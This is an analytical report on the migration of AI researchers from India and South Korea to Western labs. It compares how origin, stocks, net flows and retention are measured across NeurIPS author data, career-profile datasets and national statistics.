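# Brain drain of AI researchers from India and South Korea to Western labs, and what it means for AI safety research at home

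## What brain drain means and how a researcher's origin is defined

Brain drain is the emigration of highly educated people, usually from a poorer country to a richer one. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term is mostly used for researchers who take a first degree in Asia and then work in the United States or the United Kingdom. Many of them join Western labs, the US and UK organisations that build leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some work on AI safety, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out what serious harm they could do. India and South Korea both train researchers who take this route, and Japan is a useful comparison. Whether their leaving holds back safety research at home depends partly on what one counts.

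In *Brain Drain*, the economists Docquier and Rapoport define the term as an international transfer of human resources, mainly of educated people who move from developing to developed countries. South Korea only partly fits this definition because it is a rich country. The definition does not require harm to the home country, but in political argument the phrase nearly always means a loss of skilled people that leaves the home country worse off. The political sense is more useful, though any claim that a country is worse off needs evidence.

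The main rival term is brain circulation, in which people go abroad and then either return or keep working with colleagues at home, so that knowledge flows back. Saxenian (2002), in *Brain Circulation*, based the case for it on Silicon Valley engineers. Miin Wu took a doctorate at Stanford in 1976, saw little use for it in Taiwan, worked for American chip companies for more than a decade, and went home in 1989 to start the chip maker Macronix. Mahesh Veerina stayed in California, but his company opened a software centre in Hyderabad. These examples show that a person can be useful at home with or without moving back, but they are success stories about firms, and it isn't obvious that research works the same way. Wu is a returnee, someone who studied or worked abroad and then moved back. Returnees who come home straight after a doctorate need to be counted separately from those who come home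 after years in a Western lab.

### From a first degree to a lab

The typical path starts at a selective technical university. In India that is often one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), a group of public engineering universities with a very competitive entrance exam. In South Korea it may be KAIST, a public science and technology university in Daejeon. The usual next steps are fairly well documented. In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) followed the careers of 1,757 people who finished AI doctorates at twenty top US universities between 2014 and 2018, and added surveys and a few interviews.

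When a student applies for a US doctorate, the difficulty is mostly a lack of information. An admissions committee in Illinois may not know what a grade from a particular Indian college is worth, but a professor who studied in India probably does. Fry and Glennon found that students from low- and middle-income Asian countries were about 13 percentage points more likely than Americans to have an adviser whose first degree came from such a country, even after accounting for the student's earlier publications, the department and the adviser's standing. In their survey, 60% of immigrant students had known their adviser before starting the doctorate, compared with 45% of natives, though only 14% of the students they emailed replied.

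During the doctorate, the student interns at a technology company. The Asian students were roughly 22 percentage points more likely than Americans to do this at least once, and 27% of those surveyed said their adviser had directly helped arrange an internship, compared with 5% of Americans. An internship lets the company assess a potential hire by watching them work, so it doesn't have to interpret a foreign transcript.

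About 70% of the Asian graduates took their first job in industry, compared with 51% of Americans, and more than nine in ten graduates of every background stayed in the United States. An internship helps but isn't required, since 39% of the Asian graduates at top AI firms and half of the others there hadn't done one. Visa rules also encourage people to study in the United States before working there, because a student visa is much easier to get than a work visa.

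It is less clear how well this describes Indians and Koreans. Chinese graduates made up 20% of the sample and Indians 8%, and Fry and Glennon mostly report the two together. Koreans are grouped with Europeans and Canadians as "other immigrants", who also did more internships than Americans but by a smaller margin. The "top AI firms" come from lists of leading employers from around 2018, which include Disney and Wells Fargo as well as Google and Facebook, but leave out OpenAI. The order of the steps probably still holds for today's labs, but the percentages may not.

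Only some jobs at a lab involve safety. A safety team is a group, inside or outside a lab, that mainly works to make AI systems behave as intended or tests whether they could cause serious harm. Its members might check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates AI systems and researches their risks. Britain set up the first one in 2023. The institutes test models that companies have built, so they often need a company's cooperation to see one before its release.

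### Four ways to say where someone is from

The number of Indian or Korean members on a safety team depends on how origin is defined, and the available data often determines the definition. Career profiles list degrees, censuses record birthplace, and visa offices record citizenship. An author list may provide little more than names.

The table shows an invented team of ten at a lab in San Francisco. Each column gives each person's country of origin under one rule, with a dash for any country other than India or South Korea.

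| Team member | First degree | Birth | Citizenship | Surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Born in Chennai, IIT degree, Indian passport, Indian surname | India | India | India | India |
| 2. Born in Delhi, IIT degree, now a US citizen, Indian surname | India | India | – | India |
| 3. Born in Leicester to Indian parents, Cambridge degree, British passport, Indian surname | – | – | – | India |
| 4. Born in Pune, moved to Texas at six, US degree and passport, Indian surname | – | India | – | India |
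| 5. Born in Kathmandu, IIT degree, Nepali passport, surname Sharma | India | – | – | India |
| 6. Born in Daejeon, KAIST degree, Korean passport, Korean surname | Korea | Korea | Korea | Korea |
| 7. Born in Seoul, first degree from Michigan, Korean passport, Korean surname | – | Korea | Korea | Korea |
| 8. Born in Busan, grew up with adoptive parents in Minnesota, US degree and passport, surname Anderson | – | Korea | – | – |
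| 9. Born in Virginia to a family of English descent, US degree and passport, surname Lee | – | – | – | Korea |
| 10. Born in Ohio, US degree and passport, surname Miller | – | – | – | – |
| Indians / Koreans | 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 3 |

So the team has four Indians and Koreans by first degree, six by birth, three by citizenship and eight by surname. Even when two definitions give the same total, they can count different people. There are three Indians by first degree and three by birth, but the first group includes the Nepali with the IIT degree and the second includes the Texan who left Pune at six.

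Most counts of AI researchers define origin as the country of a researcher's first degree, and this report does the same unless it says otherwise. A diaspora researcher is then someone of Indian, Korean or Japanese origin who works in another country. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* uses this rule, as does the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which calls the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". The rule is useful for studying brain drain because it identifies the people a country's own universities trained. But when Fry and Glennon asked their survey respondents where they came from, they found that the rule had correctly labelled 98% of natives and only 81% of immigrants. The other 19% of immigrants had come to the United States by the time they started college, like a Korean who took a first degree at Michigan.

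In *Talent in, Talent out*, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026) defend the same rule with data showing that only 8% of bachelor's students in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, study internationally. This supports the rule less than it seems to, because India is not an OECD member and researchers at leading labs are not a random sample of undergraduates. Pal and colleagues also treat the first degree as a proxy for "nationality" in one place and "country of origin" in another, which is a good reason to check what any headline figure measured.

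Migration economists usually define a person's origin by birthplace. *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development* (Docquier and Rapoport, 2012) counts as a skilled immigrant anyone aged 25 or over who was born abroad and has education beyond high school. This includes people who left as children and were educated in another country. By this measure, Britain had lost 17.1% of its graduates in 2000, but the figure falls to 11.9% if those who emigrated before the age of 22 are excluded.

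Citizenship is a useful measure of origin for questions about visas. In the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), for example, people without US citizenship earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded in the United States. It is a poor measure over long careers because people naturalise. The second member of the invented team counted as Indian by this rule until the citizenship ceremony, so the number of Indians in a lab can fall in a year when nobody moves.

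Researchers can infer origin from surnames without a CV, which is useful for very large datasets. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a study in which researchers inferred the likely ethnicity of more than 1.2 million scientists from their names, then used changes of affiliation to find returnees. But a name gives information about ancestry, not about where someone has lived. If the team member from Leicester took a job in Bengaluru, this method could record a return to a country where that person had never lived. Software that also uses first names would probably classify the Virginian Lee correctly, but it wouldn't help with the team member from Leicester. Names are still useful for checking results based on another rule. Fry and Glennon repeated their analysis of advisers using nationality inferred from names and found much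 the same pattern.

### Stock, net flow and retention rate

Even when people agree on how to define a researcher's origin, counting how many people are in a place and counting how many moved may lead to opposite conclusions. A stock is the number of people in a place at one date. Net flow is arrivals minus departures over a stated period. The retention rate is the share of researchers of a given origin who work in their country of origin.

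Suppose a hypothetical country has trained 100 AI researchers. On 1 January, 90 of them work at home and 10 abroad, and 5 foreign researchers also work in the country, so its stock is 95. During the year, 8 of its own researchers leave, 2 return and 1 more foreign researcher arrives. Net flow, or arrivals minus departures, is 3 − 8 = −5. On 31 December, 84 of the original 100 work at home, a retention rate of 84%. A country can therefore retain most of the researchers it trained and still lose more researchers than it gains that year.

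The stock is now 90, but a field can lose people every year and still grow. If the universities had also produced 12 new researchers that year and all of them had stayed, the stock would be 102, up from 95, with the same negative net flow. Retention would be 96 out of 112, or about 86%.

Economists often use an emigration rate instead. Docquier and Rapoport divide the number of skilled emigrants by the total number of skilled emigrants and skilled residents. This is not exactly one minus the retention rate, because the residents include foreigners. A country that attracts many skilled foreigners will have a lower emigration rate even if its own graduates leave just as often.

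China had a net loss of AI researchers despite fairly high retention. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers authors at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In its sample, 69% of researchers of Chinese origin worked in China, and the country's net loss was 1,729. That is about the difference between the share of authors with a Chinese first degree (57%) and the share working in China (41%), multiplied by a sample of somewhat over 10,000. The loss therefore seems to be the net result of moves over whole careers, and probably shouldn't be read as the number who left in 2025.

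### When a departure is a loss

A negative net flow of researchers doesn't establish brain drain, if the term means harm to the home country. A departure is a loss only if the person would have done more for the country by staying than they do from abroad, and nobody can observe what they would have done.

Docquier and Rapoport trace how economists have modelled brain drain. In the pessimistic models of the 1970s, either the chance to emigrate has no effect on how many people get an education, or it does but the extra graduates all end up abroad. Under either assumption, emigration can only hurt the home country. In later models, the chance of a well-paid job overseas leads more people to study for a degree, and some of them never leave.

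Docquier and Rapoport give an example of a generation of 100 people, 20 of whom get a higher education. Ten of the educated and ten of the others emigrate, leaving 80 people, of whom 10, or 12.5%, are educated. Some of the original 20 studied because they hoped to leave. Based on an estimate of that effect from 127 developing countries, the educated share would have been about 13% if graduates had been no more likely to emigrate than anyone else. The loss is therefore half a percentage point, rather than the 7.5 points suggested by a comparison with the original 20%. The estimate is for graduates in general, and there's no particular reason to expect the same number for AI researchers. But the right comparison is still with the country as it would have been, which may not be the country with all its emigrants back.

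How much a country's AI safety research loses when a researcher emigrates depends a good deal on the opportunities they would have had at home. Docquier and Rapoport mention the argument that many skilled emigrants would have had no job there, or one that made poor use of their skills. A safety researcher who can't get a post or enough computing power in Bengaluru might have ended up in ordinary software work. In that case, Indian safety research loses little when they move to London, though it may have lost something earlier, when nobody created the post.

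But a few departures can do a lot of damage if the people who leave make others more productive. Docquier and Rapoport give teachers and engineers as examples of professions where shortages can have this effect. In a field with few senior people, losing one supervisor may also mean losing the students that person would have trained.

Some researchers who leave later return, and others supervise people at home or write papers with them. Published research is also open to everyone, so a researcher in Seoul can read a paper on how to test models for dangerous abilities as easily as one in San Francisco. To build on that paper, though, the researcher in Seoul needs a post, a supervisor or students, money and access to computing power, which together make up a country's research capacity.

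## What author lists and publication records show

Academic papers name their authors and usually give the authors' employers, which makes it easy to count researchers by country. In AI, the best-known counts start from the papers at NeurIPS. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, studied the authors at the 2019 and 2022 meetings. The Carnegie Endowment has since applied much the same method to the 2025 meeting and published the results in September 2026.

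NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Carnegie took career histories from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers describe their own education and jobs. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools helped process the histories and people checked the results. The final sample contains 10,280 authors (40%) with a full record from first degree to current employer.

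The sample is large but not random, because it leaves out everyone whose record is incomplete. MacroPolo's 2022 sample was smaller and random, so some of the change between the two years could come from the different sampling methods. There's no obvious reason why Indians or Koreans would leave their records incomplete more often than others, but differences of a few tenths of a percentage point probably don't mean much.

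### Where researchers trained and where they work

The country figures in the table come from Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean news report on the Carnegie study. The first three columns give each country's share of all authors in the sample.

| Country | First degree, 2022 | First degree, 2025 | Workplace, 2025 | Retention rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.3% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 68.7% |
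| United States | 19.8% | 13.3% | 34.2% | 88.7% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 77.2% |
| India | 6.2% | 4.0% | at most 2.6% | – |

South Korea shows a net loss of about 100 researchers in the sample, even though its retention rate of 77.2% is second only to that of the United States. About 586 of the 10,280 people in the sample (5.7%) took a first degree in South Korea. About 452 of them work there, and the other 134 or so work abroad. Since 487 people in the sample work in South Korea, only about 35 of them took their first degrees elsewhere.

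This suggests that South Korea's deficit comes as much from attracting too few foreigners as from losing Koreans. In this sample, the United States also loses 155 of its own graduates, but it has 2,300 researchers who trained elsewhere.

Carnegie's outflow figure for China is 1,847, which almost exactly matches the 31.3% of the 5,903 Chinese-trained authors who work outside China. This match confirms that Carnegie's flows cover whole careers.

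India's position is worse, though harder to measure. About 411 people in the sample took a first degree there. The leading workplaces are, in order, China, the United States, continental Europe, South Korea, Britain and Singapore, which has 271 people. India ranks lower, so at most 271 people in the sample work there, and at least 135 or so of its graduates must be abroad. The real number is probably much higher. MacroPolo found that one-fifth of Indian researchers worked in India in 2022. If that were still true, about 330 of the 411 would now be abroad, more than twice the Korean number.

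Carnegie describes KAIST as third in the world among institutions "producing" top AI talent, up from 15th in 2022. But Herald Economy makes clear that the ranking counts where authors work, so it is good evidence that KAIST does a lot of AI research but doesn't show where its graduates end up. No Indian institution made the ranking in either year.

The Economist counted only the first author of each paper at the same conference, by place of work. In AI the first author has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the top ten for 2025. China has 2,152 first authors and the United States 1,810, followed by South Korea with 244 and Britain with 230. South Korea's share of first authors is about 4.2%, close to Carnegie's 4.7% of all authors. The two counts aren't independent because they cover the same conference. But The Economist's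 doesn't require full career histories, so their agreement makes it less likely that incomplete profiles have badly distorted the Korean figure.

India and Japan are both outside the top ten. Australia is tenth with 86 first authors, so neither country has more than that. India has well over twenty times South Korea's population but at most about a third as many first authors. In 2016 Japan was in the top ten and South Korea was not, but South Korea has since entered it and Japan has dropped out. These counts compare how much research happens in each country, so Japan could have fallen behind without an unusual number of Japanese researchers leaving.

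### Why India's share fell

The share of authors with a first degree from India fell from 6.2% to 4.0% in three years, a drop too large to be sampling error. The 2022 sample had about 3,150 people, based on the 1,460 with Chinese first degrees, who made up 46.3% of it. In a random sample of that size, a share of 6.2% has a margin of error of a little under one percentage point. South Korea's rise from 4.8% to 5.7% is about as large as chance could produce.

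Part of the fall in India's share is a side effect of China's growth. China's share rose from 46.3% to 57.4%, which reduced everyone else's combined share from 53.7% to 42.6%. If India had kept its portion of the non-Chinese authors, its share would have fallen to 4.9%. China's growth therefore accounts for about 1.3 points of India's 2.2-point drop, and the other 0.9 points come from a decline in India's portion of the non-Chinese authors. South Korea's share rose despite the same pressure from China.

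Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to Economist figures reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

The number of Indian-trained authors has probably gone up, despite their smaller share. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, there were about 40% more Indian-trained authors in 2025 than in 2022, and the number of Korean-trained authors grew about 2.6-fold. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that India trains fewer top AI researchers than it used to, though the number it trains is growing more slowly than its competitors'.

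Carnegie also reports that "the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell". This could mean that a smaller share of Indian researchers work in the United States, which would be good news for anyone worried about brain drain. It could also mean that Indians make up a smaller share of researchers there, in which case we would learn very little about whether Indians are staying at home.

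The second reading is more likely, given how Carnegie treats China. It reports that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points. The country figures give the same result, with that share rising from about 32% in 2022 to about 36% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of Chinese-trained researchers who chose the United States fell from 31.8% to 21.2%. The first share rose while the second fell because there were so many more Chinese-trained researchers in 2025.

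This ambiguity has already made press coverage misleading. Chinese researchers had become less likely to go to the United States, but IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working there increased, which most readers would take to mean the opposite. If the sentence about India uses the same measure, it could be true even if more Indians moved to the United States, as long as the number of researchers there from other countries grew faster.

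### What the earlier editions add

In 2019, American institutions employed nearly 60% of NeurIPS authors, about six times as many as Chinese institutions. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 53% of authors worked outside the country of their first degree, and China and India together accounted for more than half of this group. By 2022, the share working abroad had fallen to 42%.

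Retention rose in both China and India. The share of Chinese-trained authors working in China went from 34% in 2019 to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian-trained authors worked abroad in 2019, and that a fifth worked in India in 2022.

Retention among conference authors can rise even if nobody who would once have emigrated decides to stay. Suppose 20 Indian-trained researchers publish at NeurIPS one year, all of them from abroad. Three years later the same 20 publish again, along with five people who have worked in Bengaluru all along and have just had their first papers accepted. Retention has gone from zero to 20%, and nobody has moved. Better research at home can raise retention just as fewer departures can. Both are good for research capacity in India, but the increase is weaker evidence about migration than it seems.

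Following the same people over time avoids this problem. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked for US organisations and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA. So China's retention of researchers doubled while most of those already in the United States stayed there. The increase seems to have come mainly from newer authors who worked in China. A similar follow-up of the Indians and Koreans from 2019 would provide better evidence on whether they return than another edition of the tracker.

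Comparisons between editions are also complicated by differences in terminology. MacroPolo's older studies used "top-tier" for all NeurIPS authors, whom it took to be roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and "most elite" for roughly the top 2%. Carnegie's 2025 study calls all NeurIPS authors "elite", so its "elite" corresponds to MacroPolo's "top-tier".

Some press reports say that 12% of top AI researchers come from India. That is about twice India's share of the top-tier group in 2022, so it can't describe that group. Most likely, someone has confused the top tier with a smaller, more selective group, for which figures are much less stable. In an earlier study, MacroPolo (2019) defined the top 1% as the 113 researchers with papers chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2018, so adding or removing one person changes a country's share by almost a percentage point.

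A website that carries MacroPolo's name also causes confusion. Its page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* claims to use data from three conferences in 2024 and 2025 and reports that China's retention rate is declining. MacroPolo's own editions and Carnegie's all indicate the opposite, so the page's figures are best ignored.

### Careers that began in India

In *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, to trace individual careers. They selected researchers with 10 to 200 publications who had listed an Indian affiliation at some point. They recorded a move when a researcher gave a new institution as their only or first-listed affiliation on two papers in a row, which should prevent a short research visit from being counted as emigration. The data covers all the sciences, so it's only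 a rough guide to AI.

Of the 97,308 researchers who began publishing in India, 27.8% later moved to the United States, the European Union or another rich country. Only 27% of those who moved published from India again. The rest, about a fifth of everyone who started in India, had not done so by the time the data ended.

Return rates for Indian scientists barely depend on the destination. About 26% of those who went first to the United States came back, compared with 27% each for the European Union and other rich countries. The United States therefore does not seem to retain them unusually well.

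These return rates are probably too low. Researchers typically left seven years after their first publication, and those who returned typically did so 12 to 14 years after that publication. Someone who left in the last few years of the data has had little time to come back, but counts as having settled abroad. Siraj and colleagues therefore treat the 73% who hadn't returned as an upper limit on permanent emigration.

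A bigger difficulty for AI is that the typical path to a Western lab runs through a US doctorate, and many students leave India before they have published anything. Suppose an IIT graduate writes a first paper as a doctoral student in Illinois and then joins a lab in San Francisco. They never publish under an Indian affiliation, so the dataset omits them. If they return to teach at an IIT instead, the dataset includes them, but as someone who began a career abroad. Siraj and colleagues excluded that group, which made up 38.2% of the authors they had collected. The study therefore misses many emigrants and returnees who took this path, and its 27% return rate shouldn't be applied to Indians in AI labs.

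The study is more useful on brain circulation. Researchers who settled abroad had, on average, between 11% and 17% of their co-authors in India. That is a real connection, but the average could reflect modest ties kept by nearly everyone or close ties kept by a few. It also doesn't show who benefits, since a co-author in Bengaluru might be a doctoral student learning a new method or a former supervisor whose name is on an old project.

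Returnees kept many of their foreign contacts. The foreign share of their co-authors fell by 16 to 19 percentage points after they came home, but stayed 32 to 40 points above that of people who had never left. Even those who never left had 52% of their co-authors abroad. Very large international collaborations, common in some parts of physics, may inflate that figure. AI has fewer of them, so the gap in AI could be quite different.

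Siraj and colleagues also compared people who moved with people who stayed and had similar citation records beforehand. The movers later received roughly 7% to 32% more citations per paper, though in most groups they published about as many papers as those who stayed. Moving may have helped their work or simply made it more visible. The movers may also have already been more ambitious or better connected than their citations suggested.

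### Who is missing from the author lists

The most serious gap in publication records for the study of Western labs is that they miss researchers who join a lab and stop submitting papers. This can make retention look better than it is. For every 100 NeurIPS authors with a Korean first degree, 77 work in South Korea and 23 abroad. If another ten work at foreign labs and publish nothing, the true retention rate is 77 out of 110, or 70%. Some researchers at Korean companies don't publish either, and counting them would raise the rate. Career profiles and the contributor lists for particular models include more of both groups.

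Company research has become less prominent at NeurIPS. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were all among the ten largest workplaces for NeurIPS authors, with Google first. By 2025, Google was seventh and the other two had dropped out of the top ten. This could be because companies publish less or because universities, especially Chinese ones, publish much more, but author lists don't show which.

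Counting students as researchers also makes these figures harder to interpret. MacroPolo's 2019 figures for US institutions included current graduate students, and it calculated that the United States would lose nearly 20% of its researchers if it cancelled the visas of all foreign students. A Korean doctoral student in Illinois counts as a researcher abroad even if they plan to go home, while a doctoral student at KAIST counts towards South Korea's retention rate even if they have already accepted a job in London. Since first authors are so often students, a high retention rate may partly show that Koreans can now do a good doctorate at home, but it doesn't show whether they stay afterwards.

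MacroPolo used the location of an institution's headquarters for some of its 2019 figures and the location of the researcher for others. An Indian employee at Google's Bengaluru office would count toward the American total under the first rule and the Indian total under the second. The choice of rule could noticeably change India's total because many foreign technology companies have research offices there.

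All of the AI counts also rely on a single conference, NeurIPS. It is broad, and Carnegie describes its authors as working on model capabilities, efficiency, adaptation and compression, among other things. But the trackers don't separate out safety research, and some of that research appears only in reports by labs and AI safety institutes. The national totals would be consistent with South Korea having 487 people in the sample but hardly anyone working on safety, or with India having a small group of NeurIPS authors who are unusually interested in it.

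Finally, the trackers define origin by first degree, so they undercount the Indian and South Korean diasporas by missing researchers who emigrated before university. MacroPolo (2019) also looked at high schools where it had the information, but academic CVs seldom list them. Whether these researchers belong in a count of brain drain is debatable, since their home countries paid for their schooling but not for their degrees.

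## What career profiles and official statistics show

Career profiles cover many of the people whom author lists miss, because researchers who no longer publish usually still have a LinkedIn page that lists their jobs with places and dates. A data firm uses these lists to work out which country each person was in for every month or year, and records a migration whenever the country changes. If someone lists a job in Bengaluru until June and one in London from July, the firm counts a departure from India and an arrival in Britain.

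Migration figures based on career profiles usually show where people worked but not where they came from. A German engineer who goes home after two years in Bengaluru counts as a departure from India, just like an IIT graduate who leaves for London. As with publication records, people who leave as students are easy to miss, because they may have no Indian job to list.

Data firms also have to decide who works in AI. BCG, a consulting firm, counts anyone who lists at least one skill from a set that includes reinforcement learning, data science and Apache Hadoop, a program for processing large datasets. Many of those people have never done AI research, let alone safety research. BCG reserves the term "research talent" for people with doctorates, which leaves out lab researchers who don't have one.

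### India's net outflow in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, uses data from Zeki, a firm that has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. In 2025, 50,460 of them were in India, 5,960 in South Korea and 6,280 in Japan.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a net flow for 2025 of −16.92 for India, −1.75 for South Korea and 0.00 for Japan. These are 12-month rolling averages, but neither the chapter containing them nor the report's appendix states the unit.

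The figures are almost certainly in people per month. The values for all 21 countries are whole numbers of twelfths, rounded to two decimal places. India's −16.92, for example, is −203 divided by 12. Averaging twelve monthly counts of people would produce this pattern, and it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 12 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals fit it. Over a year, the 11 countries with a negative flow lose a total of 498 people, and the eight with a positive flow gain 502. We would expect the totals to be this close if the figures count people who move from one of these countries to another.

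The table multiplies the monthly figures by twelve and compares them with the number of people in each country.

| Country | People in Zeki's data | Net flow per month | Net flow per year | Yearly net flow as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50,460 | −16.92 | −203 | −0.40% |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.08 | −85 | −0.27% |
| Brazil | 11,100 | −3.58 | −43 | −0.39% |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.58 | −31 | −0.47% |
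| Germany | 48,520 | −2.42 | −29 | −0.06% |
| Israel | 5,190 | −1.92 | −23 | −0.44% |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −1.75 | −21 | −0.35% |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00% |

ETV Bharat and ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) both report that India had the largest net outflow of any country. This is true of the 21 countries in the data, but India also has the second-largest talent pool, after the United States. Its net loss was small relative to that pool, at one person in 250, and this rate is fairly ordinary among the countries that are losing people. It is slightly lower than the rates for Singapore and Israel and about the same as those for Brazil and South Korea. The rates for the smaller countries depend on a few dozen people, so their order could easily change from one year to the next.

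ThePrint also writes that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, which doesn't follow. A country could send far more people abroad than India and still have a positive net flow if even more arrived, as may well be the case for the United States.

India's departures must also be higher than its net loss of 203, because some people arrived. The World Bank's *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI* used LinkedIn data on skilled digital workers and found between two and three departures from India for every arrival. If the same ratio held for Zeki's group, roughly 300 to 400 people would have left and 100 to 200 would have arrived.

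### Whether the outflow has really collapsed

India used to lose far more people. The chapter prints only the 2025 values for most countries, but the scale on India's chart runs down to −350 people a month, compared with −40 for South Korea and Japan. Chart scales usually end a little beyond the most extreme value, so India probably lost about 300 people a month at its worst, or 3,600 a year. Stanford HAI describes the line on the Index's website as a "sharply negative flow" that "rebounds near the end". The US net gain shrank similarly, from 324.6 people a month in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

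ThePrint suggests that Indian researchers are beginning to stay at home because the United States has become less accessible. That is plausible, but part of the fall may come from out-of-date profiles. Zeki assumes that people who haven't updated their profiles still live in their last known location. A researcher who moved from Hyderabad to Seattle in autumn 2025 without updating their profile would still count as living in Hyderabad. Data for the most recent year will therefore tend to undercount moves in both directions. A rolling average smooths the line but doesn't correct the undercount.

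Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the last year alone. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found a drop of 19% among internationally mobile people with doctorates, the steepest of any group it covered. Both figures could be accurate, since BCG's includes other destinations and isn't specific to AI. But an 80% fall in one year is large enough to be worth checking against the next edition of the Index, because some people who moved recently may not have updated their profiles yet.

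Zeki's group has more than eight times as many people in India as in South Korea, while the Carnegie sample of NeurIPS authors discussed earlier has more people in South Korea. One reason for the difference is that only 18.5% of the group's members in India have doctorates, compared with 42.5% in South Korea and 35.7% in Japan.

Zeki may also be missing many South Koreans. South Korea has 2.7% as many people as the United States in Zeki's data, but about 14% as many in Carnegie's. Zeki collects career histories from the open web, which may work less well for profiles in Korean. If the people it misses are less internationally mobile than those it finds, South Korea's true rate of loss is lower than 0.35%.

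### LinkedIn's migration rate

LinkedIn calculates its own rate, the net number of AI workers moving to a country per 10,000 LinkedIn members there. According to Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), another chapter of the Index, the 2025 rate was −0.35 in South Korea and −1.28 in India. Hungary (−2.74) and Slovakia (−1.78) both lost AI workers at a higher rate than India, which is another reason not to single India out.

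The second decimal place in these rates probably doesn't mean much. The chapter's two charts of the 2025 rates differ for several countries. Luxembourg's rate is 5.23 in the first and 7.76 in the second, and Britain's is 1.04 in the first and 0.62 in the second. India and South Korea appear in only one of the charts.

Other publications describe the base of the rate differently. The Asia Business Daily's *"The More Capable, the More They Leave"... Korea's AI Talent Outflow Worsens*, which covers a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry report, gives South Korea's 2024 net outflow as 0.36 per 10,000 people. HolonIQ's *Net migration flows per 10,000 LinkedIn members with AI skills in Japan* (2025) uses only LinkedIn members with AI skills as the base.

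Neither alternative gives a believable result for South Korea. The country has about 52 million inhabitants, so a loss of 0.36 per 10,000 people would be roughly 1,900 AI workers a year. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, estimates that the country has only about 57,000 AI workers, so it would be losing over 3% of them a year, about ten times Zeki's rate. If the rate were per 10,000 members with AI skills, South Korea would be losing about two people a year, too few to explain the reports written about it.

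The result is much more reasonable with all LinkedIn members as the base. About 105 in every 10,000 South Korean members have AI skills. A net loss of 0.35 from those 105 is 0.33% a year, almost the same as the 0.35% in Zeki's data. The two sources define AI workers very differently, so the close match is partly luck, but it still suggests that the loss is small.

For India, the same calculation gives a loss of about 1.3% a year, three times Zeki's rate. LinkedIn's low coverage of India may explain some of the gap. According to the methodological note *LinkedIn data* on the OECD's AI policy website, LinkedIn normally includes a country only if its members make up at least 40% of the workforce there. India falls short, but LinkedIn includes it because of its economic importance. Indians with a LinkedIn profile are presumably more likely than other Indians to work for international companies,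 and so more likely to move abroad.

Sources also disagree on South Korea's figure for 2024. *Korea shows sluggish progress in AI development* (Lee, 2025) reports that net AI talent migration rose from 0.41 in 2023 to 1.51 in 2024 and describes this as a growing outflow. But a positive figure would be a net inflow, so either the sign or the number must be wrong. The Chamber's 0.36 is more credible because it is close to the 2025 value and the outflow probably didn't almost quadruple in a year.

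The Chamber also ranks South Korea 35th of the 38 OECD countries, but that rank makes its losses look worse than they are. Many countries have rates close to zero, so a small change can move one of them several places. In 2025, five OECD members had a higher rate of loss than South Korea, including Greece at −0.37.

The latest LinkedIn figures don't cover Japan. HolonIQ's chart, which uses LinkedIn data for 2019 to 2023, shows an outflow of 0.3 in 2019, followed by a turnaround. Together with the zero in Zeki's data, this suggests that roughly as many AI researchers now move to Japan as leave it. Japan's fall out of the top ten at NeurIPS therefore probably has causes other than recent emigration.

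### The Bank of Korea's count of AI workers abroad

*Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals* (Suh, Han and Oh, 2025), from the Bank of Korea, is the most detailed study of South Korea. It uses a database from Revelio Labs, which compiles public LinkedIn profiles. The sample is about 1.1 million people who worked in South Korea at some point between 2010 and 2024, and anyone with at least one AI skill counts as an AI worker. By this definition, South Korea had about 57,000 AI workers in 2024, about 58% of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate.

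Another 11,000 or so worked abroad, about 16% of the total, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). In other fields, about 10% of workers are abroad. The 16% share makes sense only if the 57,000 are all in South Korea, which makes 11,000 people 16.2% of a total of 68,000. If the 57,000 included the people abroad, the share would be 19%.

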